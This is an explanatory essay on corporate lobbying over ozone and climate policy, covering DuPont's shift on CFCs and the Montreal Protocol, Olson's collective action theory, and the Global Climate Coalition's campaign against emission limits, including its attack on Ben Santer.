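# How concentrated fossil fuel industries organized against climate policy, and why CFC producers came to accept controls

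## Why a few large firms can be easy to regulate and hard to beat

In the late twentieth century, governments took up two kinds of damage to the atmosphere caused by products that large companies sold. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer, and carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas was warming the climate. The CFC producers fought controls for about a decade and then supported an international treaty to limit their own product. Many coal, oil, utility and manufacturing companies worked together to oppose binding limits on greenhouse gases, and did so for far longer. The contrast matters to anyone who wants to regulate a concentrated industry, where a few firms account for most of the output. The companies that develop the most capable AI models are a recent example.

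A few large companies can settle terms with a regulator, but they can just as easily plan a campaign against regulation together. A popular explanation for why CFC producers accepted controls while fossil fuel companies fought them is that few companies made CFCs. An article in Capital Chemist gave this great weight, arguing that CFC production was a small, narrow trade compared with the energy industries, so its members could more easily see a business case for substitutes. This explanation has some merit, but coal, oil and gas also have very large producers, with trade associations and a great deal of money, and those producers used their organization to resist climate policy.

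### The two problems and their treaties

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foams and aerosol sprays and used them to clean electronic parts. Because they are so stable, they also reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985 and adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, the treaty froze consumption at 1986 levels, then required a 20 percent cut by June 1994 and a further 30 percent by June 1999, with a ten-year exemption for developing countries.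 Later revisions, beginning in London in 1990, replaced these cuts with a phase-out.

Unlike CFCs, which had a short list of uses, fossil fuels ran power stations, vehicles, factories and farms, and heated homes. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, describes the sources of warming as part of every country's industrial infrastructure. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change aimed to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it set no binding numerical targets for any country. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol committed developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. It set no binding limits for developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol had bound them too but given them extra time.

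### How concentrated each industry was

Five chemical firms in four countries dominated CFC production: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. DuPont was by far the largest. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put its share in the mid-1970s at nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

The best-known count for fossil fuels comes from Carbon Majors, a database which the think tank InfluenceMap maintains. It starts from each producer's output and attributes to that producer the emissions from its own operations and from burning what it sold, according to InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database*. On that basis, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From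 32 Companies*. In 2019 it took 38 companies to reach half, so the industry has recently become more concentrated. The 2024 figure should not be applied to the 1990s.

Thirty-two companies account for half the total, which is a lot of concentration for something the whole world uses, but CFC production was far more concentrated. The five largest emitters of 2024, all state-controlled, together made up 18 percent, less than DuPont's share of CFC capacity alone. The five largest investor-owned companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP, together made up 5.5 percent. The popular explanation is therefore roughly right that CFCs came from fewer companies, but it doesn't explain why companies with such modest shares of the world market organized so well against climate policy.

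### Olson's argument about small groups

The standard starting point is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what most writers of the time assumed. If a group of farmers wins a tariff, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who never paid dues to the farmers' organization. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes that others pay, and since the others reason the same way, the organization may never form. The difficulty of getting many parties to pay for something that benefits all of them, whether or not they pay, is called the collective action problem.

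In *Collective action*, Olson (2008) argues that large groups overcome the free-rider problem only through compulsion, such as making union membership a condition of the job, or through private rewards for members, such as insurance or technical advice. Small groups may need neither, because each member keeps a larger share of the benefit it produces. If two identical firms share an industry, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does. With ten firms, each gets a tenth, and with a million parties, each gets a millionth.

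Olson also stated when one member of a group will pay the full cost of a common benefit. If the benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a fraction F of it, that member gains by paying the full cost when F × V is greater than C. Lobbying has uncertain results, so the benefit here has to be an expected one. A firm pays for a campaign alone when its share of the threatened loss, multiplied by how much the campaign raises the chance of avoiding that loss, is greater than the campaign's cost.

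Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $400 million, and a $2 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing from 60 percent to 50 percent. The campaign is worth 10 percent of $400 million, or $40 million, to the industry as a whole. Whether any firm pays for it depends on how many firms share the loss.

| Invented example | Four equal firms | Four hundred equal firms |
|---|---|---|
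| Loss to each firm if the rule passes | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected gain to each firm from the campaign | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Cost of the campaign | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does it pay one firm to fund it alone? | Yes | No |

The four hundred firms would all be better off if each put in $5,000, because each would gain $100,000 in expectation. But any one of them would do better still by keeping its $5,000 and letting the other 399 pay. With these numbers, a firm would pay the whole amount alone if it bore more than 5 percent of the loss, as every firm would in an industry of fewer than twenty equal firms.

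Firms are rarely equal in size, and this inequality helps them organize. If one firm bears a quarter of the loss and three hundred small ones split the rest, the big firm still gains $10 million from a $2 million campaign, so it will pay for the campaign even though the industry has 301 members. The small firms then benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. It fits what political scientists had found in American trade associations: in almost half of them, a handful of members bore nearly 50 percent of the cost.

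Even a small group of firms tends to spend too little on fighting a rule. Suppose a second campaign would cost $15 million and cut the chance of the rule by another ten percentage points. That cut is worth $40 million to the industry but only $10 million to each of four firms, so none of them would pay for the campaign alone. They could split the bill at $3.75 million each, and they have reason to bargain until they do, because each would notice at once if another dropped out. Among four hundred firms, one firm dropping out wouldn't change any other firm's decision, so they never start bargaining.

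The condition also helps explain the behavior of fossil fuel companies. It multiplies a firm's share by the total at stake, so a campaign can be worthwhile even for a firm with a small share if the total loss is large enough. In the example, a firm with 1 percent of the industry would not pay for a campaign if the rule cost $400 million. If the rule cost $40 billion, the same firm would expect to gain $40 million by spending $2 million. An oil company with 1 or 2 percent of world output could similarly gain from campaigning against a carbon limit, while a CFC producer with a quarter of its market had much less money at risk.

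Olson argued that single industries win tariffs and tax loopholes because they are usually the only organized party on such questions. He did not think business as a whole was all-powerful, because it is a large group and has the same problems as other large groups. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for thousands of companies, got about half its money from about 5 percent of its members and often lost its political fights. A climate policy that affects every energy user falls somewhere between these two cases, because it affects a great many companies but a few have enough at stake to fund the lobbying themselves.

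### What small numbers do for the regulator

The features that help firms organize also save a government work, most obviously in bargaining. In 1988 the makers of plastic foam food packaging agreed to give up the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the whole group, 15 companies represented by one trade association, had worked this out in meetings with the US Environmental Protection Agency and three environmental groups. Having so few companies made the deal quick to arrange once they wanted one, but their willingness had other causes. McDonald's and other customers had warned them that they would stop buying, and a substitute was already on sale at slightly higher cost. The companies also used only about 2 percent of the CFCs in the United States.

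Information is also easier to gather when an industry has only a few firms. Through their trade association, DuPont and the other chemical companies had built what Maxwell and Briscoe call a reliable reporting system, so CFC production quantities were known. After the treaty, thirteen producers from around the world pooled their testing of substitutes, and within months they had set up one program for toxicity and another for environmental effects. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, contrasts these producers with the firms that used CFCs, which ranged from small refrigeration repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers and were too diverse to coordinate in the same way.

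Compliance is also easier to check when there are few producers. A government that limits CFC production has a few chemical plants to watch, while one that limits use must track the gas into spray cans, foam factories and millions of refrigerators. Regulators could in principle control fossil fuels the same way, at the mine and the well, but there are more producers to watch. States owned 16 of the 20 largest emitters in 2024, so the government that would do the checking often has its own revenue at stake.

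But if only a few companies understand a technology, the regulator depends on them to say what is possible. Falkner notes that the governments negotiating over ozone never seriously considered running their own research programs to find substitutes. How fast they thought they could make cuts therefore depended largely on the chemical companies' investment decisions and statements about what could be done by when.

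### What concentration predicts

Statistical studies give little support to the prediction, drawn from Olson's theory, that concentrated industries will be more active in politics than scattered ones. In *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005), Hansen, Mitchell and Drope reviewed 15 earlier studies and found none in which concentration consistently predicted the political activity of individual firms. They also found little support in their own tests of the thousand largest American corporations and the largest foreign investors in the United States, which tried several definitions of each firm's market and counted lobbying as well as campaign money. Part of their explanation is that companies often lobby for benefits only they will receive, such as a government contract or relief from a particular enforcement action, so there is no free-riding to overcome.

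McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, also found that more concentrated industries did not spend a significantly different share of their revenue on lobbying, using nearly a million US lobbying records from 1999 to 2017. Oliver, in *The Paradox of Group Size*, raises a different objection to the theory. Larger groups have more resources and more members who might contribute, so a large group may well contain the few willing contributors it needs.

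Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and political organization*, found that American industries with more competition tended to lobby through a common trade association, while firms in concentrated industries lobbied more individually. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which each of four firms can afford a campaign by itself, but it counts against the assumption that a few large firms will always lobby together.

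This evidence covers averages across many industries and mostly ordinary business. It is less informative about cases where one rule threatens an industry's main product and the stakes in Olson's condition become very large. Concentration seems to make joint action easier for firms that want it, but how much they spend, and whether they spend it together, also depends on other things.

Concentration does not determine whether firms lobby for or against a rule. A firm has reason to pay for a campaign alone when the campaign's expected value to it, whether as a gain or an avoided loss, exceeds the cost. Suppose two of the four invented firms own a substitute and would each make $150 million if the rule passed, while the other two would still each lose $100 million. A campaign that raises the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points is worth $15 million to each of the first two firms,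 and one that lowers it by ten points is worth $10 million to each of the others. If a campaign costs $2 million, all four have reason to lobby, two for the rule and two against it.

Something close to this happened with CFCs. Much the same few firms dominated the market while the industry went from opposing regulation to supporting it. The producers resisted controls from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, while European producers were still resisting, and by the end of 1987 the leading producers had all declared their support for the Montreal Protocol.

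## How CFC producers moved from resistance to support

DuPont led both the industry's resistance to controls and its later support for them. In 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their theory, DuPont had more than half of US capacity for CFCs, which it sold as Freon. CFCs were bulk chemicals, cheap to make but costly to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants near large markets and the biggest producer had the lowest costs.

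DuPont and other chemical companies first put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. The promise required little of the company at the time and left it to judge which research was credible. A company spokesman also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

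According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, a trade magazine in July 1975 quoted DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense". If the quotation is accurate, it is at odds with his reputation. Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry did itself more harm than good by habitually fighting environmental laws in public. Under him, DuPont helped Congress draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its own trade association to support a law making companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. But it kept resisting rules aimed at its own products, including CFCs.

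### The aerosol ban

Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and the companies that filled them began giving up CFCs before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols.

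In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the ozone theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed phasing out CFC aerosols the next month anyway, and the ban took effect in October 1978, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute. The ban required little new research because cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed, as Dugoua (2025) notes in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*.

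The ban was much harder on the producers. It left them with excess capacity, and competition for the remaining buyers kept CFC prices flat in real terms for over a decade. Most European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other US producers lost 20 percent of the world market because their government had acted alone. This experience helps explain why DuPont later insisted that any new limits apply to its foreign competitors too.

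### The Alliance and the end of substitute research

In April 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned to the other uses of CFCs. Blum (1980), the agency's deputy head, said in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that the United States would propose holding production at its 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year. The agency planned to ban CFCs entirely in the end. DuPont responded by helping found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought the few producers together with the many companies that bought from them.

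Historians disagree about how much the Alliance mattered. Dugoua writes that US industry blocked the EPA's plan. Maxwell and Briscoe think the plan would probably have stalled even without a lobby, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans. Other developments favored the industry. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation. In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent.

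DuPont also stopped funding its search for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on this work in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, and by 1980 it had published a list of compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses. They all cost more than CFCs, and some candidates had proved toxic. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Other manufacturers ended their programs around the same time, for the same reason.

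This was sound business reasoning, since no customer would pay several times as much for a chemical that did the same job. It also created a deadlock, because companies could tell governments that restrictions were impractical until a substitute was ready, but none would be ready until governments restricted CFCs.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's modelling

In the spring of 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The hole was a seasonal loss of about 40 percent over an area the size of the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times. Atmospheric models had predicted a slow thinning over many decades. Scientists did not yet agree on whether CFCs or natural processes caused the hole, but its discovery revived public concern. By 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that only an 85 percent reduction would stop chlorine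 from building up in the atmosphere.

DuPont had a separate reason to reconsider. In the early 1980s it had argued for waiting for more research, partly on the grounds that world CFC production was not growing. By the middle of the decade, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the decline in aerosol use, and forecasters expected demand to keep rising several percent a year.

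In June 1986, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Mac McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, began to work out how this growth would affect the ozone layer. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Almost every scenario they tried produced a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed was also worried about strict US regulation, which he and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

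DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of policy, which spared the company from breaking openly with its customers. Then, in a statement circulated in late September 1986, DuPont backed an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, and it expected significant ozone depletion only if emissions grew to three to five times those levels. But because scientists might need decades to determine how much growth was safe, DuPont now thought a worldwide limit would be prudent. It wanted any further US rules to be consistent with the international agreement.

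DuPont also admitted in the statement that, with the right incentives, companies could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years. This gave the EPA and environmental groups an industry estimate to support their demand for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

### The money in substitutes

The most promising substitutes were close chemical relatives of CFCs. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine and does not deplete ozone.

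Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's managers understood how switching to CFC substitutes could help the business. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large buyers heavy discounts. The substitutes needed difficult chemical engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could make them. Producers could sell them as specialty chemicals, in smaller volumes and at higher margins. DuPont already had a research base and some progress to build on.

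CFC substitutes were expected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. In 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman gave a lower range of two to five times. At five times the price, a producer could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still take in the same revenue, although its costs would also be higher.

Manufacturers that bought CFCs could bear such prices because the chemicals were a small part of the cost of their products. For a hypothetical $500 refrigerator containing $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at 5 to 10 times the price would add $8 to $18 to the cost, or less than 4 percent. Manufacturers worried more about timing. They wanted to introduce the new chemicals along with new models and avoid making existing equipment obsolete.

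Even so, no manufacturer had a reason to pay the extra $8 while its competitors could still buy CFCs. The substitutes would have a market only if governments took CFCs away from everyone. A cap on production was enough to start creating that market, because a company planning to grow would not design its products around a chemical whose supply could not grow.

DuPont also had little to lose if the plan failed. CFCs made up only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, according to Falkner, and about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's.

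### European reluctance and the treaty

European producers, unlike their American competitors, still had their aerosol customers, and their governments were less inclined to regulate them. The European producers suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had made a technical breakthrough. After some persuasion, they accepted the idea of a global limit, but only one high enough for output to keep growing.

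The CFC producers' governments were divided. In February 1987, after a week of talks in Vienna, the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, accused some participants of caring more about short-term profits than about future generations. A New York Times report from the talks, kept in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024), placed West Germany close to the American position and Britain at the opposite extreme. The conference chairman expected a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut, which Benedick called "simply ridiculous". The West Germans were ready to accept a 50 percent cut.

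In March 1987, six months before the treaty, some American officials also doubted that a substitute for the main refrigerants was at hand. In questions prepared for a White House meeting that month, the Commerce Department complained that the EPA's whole plan seemed to rest on one compound, HFC-134a. The department called it a "mysterious substance" that the EPA expected to get from an unnamed company outside the five known producers.

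That September DuPont supported the treaty, including its eventual 50 percent cut. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it did so because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out under US law, and because US officials could assure the company that the terms gave European producers no advantage. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, then grudgingly accepted it.

DuPont had accepted that CFC production should stop growing, but when the treaty was adopted, it still disputed the need to reduce production. Its spokeswoman Cathy Forte told the Los Angeles Times that the cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". She also said substitutes were five to seven years away, whereas the company had said roughly five the year before. The Alliance estimated that a freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion by 2000.

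### The 1988 reversal

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, refused in a letter of March 4, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would end CFC production. It gave no timetable at first and later set a target of 2000.

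DuPont presented this as a decision about science. Dwight Bedsole, a manager at the company, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account. They argue that DuPont had in effect chosen to leave the CFC business in 1986, and that its managers knew the panel's findings would bring earlier deadlines. The vice-president for external affairs also wanted DuPont to get the credit for announcing a phase-out before any competitor. An ICI official said it had been clear for some time that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear.

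The announcement still carried risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described a $2.7 billion-a-year market that DuPont dominated and could now lose. The main hope for replacing CFCs in refrigeration, HFC-134a, faced at least five years of safety tests. In similar tests, a promising replacement for a CFC solvent used in electronics had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Customers were nervous too, since American manufacturers had used CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made the year before.

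### The race for substitutes

DuPont revived its research program in 1986 and spent over $30 million on CFC substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. According to Falkner, only large firms with global sales could hope to win the race to develop them. Some pooled their research, as Atochem did with Allied-Signal. In 1988 observers did not expect anyone to produce HFC-134a commercially before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

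This sudden burst of work helps test the Europeans' suspicion that the companies had been hiding a finished substitute. Dugoua counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate molecules, and compared the counts with those for industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 percent under a different statistical method, and articles rose by similar or larger amounts.

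Dugoua found that patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually, with a statistically significant increase only from 1989. If companies had been hiding a breakthrough, they would have rushed to patent it once the treaty was signed, and patents would have risen suddenly. Patents don't capture everything a firm knows, but trade secrets were hard to keep in this industry, and a company that delayed filing risked losing its claim to a competitor. Chemists had known many of the substitute molecules for decades, but they still had to learn how to make them cheaply, whether they were safe, and how to adapt equipment to use them. The popular view that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available is therefore only half right.

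European producers soon followed DuPont and in some respects overtook it. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. The following April it moved its target date to 1995, and in 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. Falkner notes that Greenpeace's campaign against Hoechst peaked only after these decisions. The company was already moving from low-profit bulk chemicals to specialties, and CFCs were too small a business to be worth the bad publicity.

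The producers had misjudged their customers, however. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. Electronics companies had long insisted that they needed the solvent CFC-113, but they found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In Germany, Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt manufacturer launch a refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market, which reduced sales of Hoechst's HFCs. In the United States, Congress took some of the producers' expected gains by taxing the windfall profits they made as CFCs became scarce.

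### Defending HCFCs and HFCs

After giving up on CFCs, the producers began to defend their replacements with familiar arguments. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but these also destroy ozone, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. The company told Congress in 1990 that other technologies could not yet replace CFCs in every use, and that even the threat of regulating HCFCs would discourage investment and keep customers using CFCs for longer. The concern was reasonable, because a refrigerator maker would hesitate to redesign its products around a chemical that might soon be illegal, but DuPont also had a financial interest in raising it, having just invested in HCFCs.

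The argument had some success. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990, they set only a voluntary end date for HCFCs, 2020 if possible and 2040 at the latest. Two years later, after heavy lobbying by US chemical and air-conditioning companies, the US delegation won permission to use HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. But producers lost in US law, where the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 limited HCFCs and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production.

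DuPont's statements about CFCs also changed as its plans did. In January 1990 it warned Congress that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry predictions. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President Bush then moved the US deadline to the end of 1995. By 1993 DuPont was preparing to stop making CFCs a year before that deadline, but the government asked it to continue after carmakers warned that 140 million cars still needed them for their air conditioners.

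HFCs caused a different problem because they are powerful greenhouse gases. Producers knew of this concern when they chose HFCs and largely ignored warnings that governments might later regulate them. In 2014 the Alliance, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, announced support for policies to cut HFC emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

### Profit, regulation, science or culture

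Profit explains why DuPont could accept regulation, but not why it changed its position in 1986. Margins had been thin since the late 1970s and the candidate substitutes were known by 1980, yet DuPont shelved them. It is also unclear whether the producers ended up better off. Falkner calls the treaty a "second best" outcome for companies that had spent ten years fighting regulation and then had to pay for the switch to substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe see at least the prospect of a more profitable business, though they acknowledge that taxes, bans and lost customers reduced the gains.

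The threat of US regulation fits the timing better than the prospect of higher profits does. American and European producers had much the same long-term interest in selling substitutes, but the American companies, which had already faced one national ban and expected another, moved first. If higher profits had been enough, the European producers ICI and Atochem should have moved just as quickly.

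Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, mainly credits an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied governments and companies with evidence and won over both the United States and DuPont. DuPont gave a similar account in 2007, testifying that it had committed to a phase-out voluntarily after evaluating the science. Its reversal three weeks after Heckert's refusal is hard to explain without the Ozone Trends Panel. But Falkner points out that the panel's findings did not require any particular policy, and that most companies using CFCs continued to defend the 50 percent cut. The evidence also made stricter laws more likely, so DuPont had both scientific and political motives to change its position, and these are difficult to separate. In 1986, by contrast, nobody had yet established what caused the ozone hole, and the science that influenced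 DuPont was mostly its own forecast of the effects of CFC growth.

Patent expiry does not explain why DuPont abandoned CFCs, although some observers have suggested it does. Companies had sold CFCs since around 1930, so the original patents would have expired decades before 1986. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that companies supported the treaty because CFCs were no longer under patent and the replacements would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision, though their denial alone proves little. The lack of patent protection may help explain why margins were thin, and new patents may have made the substitutes more attractive.

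Maxwell and Briscoe also credit DuPont's culture, arguing that Shapiro's habit of working with officials survived there and helped the company notice an opportunity that other firms missed. That culture may have made DuPont quicker and more skillful, but the company did not behave this way consistently. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents to study its emissions of PFOA, a toxic chemical it released for six decades, including the years when it was winning praise for giving up CFCs. Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, finds that the company became much more sustainable after its chief executive called for a new "corporate environmentalism" in 1989, but that its record remained poor in some areas. Rome also notes that DuPont briefly belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, the main business group opposing mandatory cuts in greenhouse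 gases.

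## How the Global Climate Coalition fought binding emission limits

DuPont was an early member of the Global Climate Coalition (GCC). On July 27, 1989, W. Ross Stevens III of DuPont gave the coalition's first testimony to Congress, sixteen months after the company announced that it would end CFC production. He argued that the evidence of harm from climate change was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, that the United States should not act alone, and that industry scientists should take part in any research.

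The coalition was then about a month old. The National Association of Manufacturers had started it in June as a project of its air quality task force, with 16 organizations that met monthly. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, names two events that prompted it. In the summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about global warming in a presentation that industry considered "very alarmist". The Montreal Protocol had also just imposed mandatory cuts on the chemical industry, and the founders wanted to organize early enough to avoid the same outcome for carbon dioxide.

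By September 1990 the coalition was arguing that the science was uncertain, that emission cuts would damage the economy, and that any agreement had to include developing countries. It used these three arguments for the rest of its existence.

### Members and money

The GCC grew to 43 members within weeks, peaked at 79 in June 1991, and then had between 45 and 70 for most of the decade. In October 1991 it separated from the manufacturers' association because only recognized nonprofit organizations could take part in the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro.

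By Brulle's counts, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the coalition's members on average, and coal, steel and rail companies made up about as much again, for a combined 45 percent. Many of the utilities burned coal, steelmakers needed it, and railroads carried it. Oil and gas averaged 15 percent, and chemicals and transportation 12 percent each. These counts suggest that the coalition was not an oil industry front, though people often describe it as one. The Guardian, in a passage quoted in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, called it "dominated by Exxon".

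The number of members is a poor measure of power, though. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, was one member but represented all the major oil companies. Oil executives also held important posts. According to *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a study of the coalition's internal papers by the Climate Investigations Center, an advocacy group, the first chairman came from Phillips Petroleum, and API's William O'Keefe chaired the operating committee from 1994 and later became executive director. But his predecessor as director, John Shlaes, came from the utilities' trade association, and a Mobil scientist shared the chair of the science committee with a manager from Illinois Power, a coal-burning utility. Brulle concludes that nobody knows how the members divided control. The coalition looks like an alliance between oil and the industries that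 mined, burned or hauled coal, although these sectors did not always want the same climate policy.

This membership also helps explain how such a large group overcame the collective action problem. Many members were trade associations, which had already persuaded their own members to pay dues. The GCC's dues were also low, at $2,500 to $10,000 a year in 1994, a tiny sum for a large utility facing limits on carbon dioxide. In return, members got inside information, much like the private rewards in Olson's theory. The coalition followed the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and reported back to them. This work took about 30 percent of its committees' spending in the mid-1990s, and more than $78,000 in 1996.

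The GCC's recorded spending totaled $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001, peaking at just over $2 million in 1997. The manufacturers' association paid the bills before 1994, and no accounts survive from those years. The total also excludes what members spent themselves. In 1993, for example, API paid a public relations firm $1.8 million for a letter and telephone campaign against a proposed tax on fossil fuels, according to DeSmog. Climate Investigations Center reports that GCC members gave $63 million to members of Congress between 1989 and 1999, but companies of this size had many reasons to give, so not all of it should be counted as spending on climate policy.

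### The attack on Ben Santer

In its second major assessment, completed in December 1995, the IPCC found for the first time that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The statement was cautious, and three-quarters of the paragraph around it dealt with uncertainties. But it undercut the coalition's first argument just as governments were negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol.

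The finding rested on Chapter 8 of the report, whose lead author was Ben Santer, an atmospheric scientist at a US government laboratory. Scientists and government delegates had accepted the chapter at a meeting in Madrid that November and asked for changes, which Santer made in early December. He clarified some passages and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one.

The following May, the GCC sent journalists and members of Congress an analysis comparing the two versions. "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'" alleged that Santer had deleted doubts about the human role in warming. The trade newspaper Energy Daily reported the charge on May 22. On June 12 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, repeated it in the Wall Street Journal and accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Seitz had not attended the meetings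 or contacted Santer.

Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, checked the charges against the panel's rules. Schneider had taken part in the review and signed Santer's reply to Seitz, so he was not neutral, but their case is strong. Under the rules, authors had to respond to comments. A co-chairman of the working group had specifically authorized the changes, and none of the 96 governments represented in Madrid supported the accusation. Edwards and Schneider concede that the coalition had found a real gap, because the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter had been accepted. In an editorial, *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but said the edits might have shifted the chapter slightly toward the report's overall conclusions.

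The attack took up most of Santer's summer, but it did not achieve its immediate purpose. At a UN conference in Geneva that July, governments endorsed the report, and the US delegation announced it would now support binding emission targets. One IPCC official told Brulle that the campaign had been "totally ineffective".

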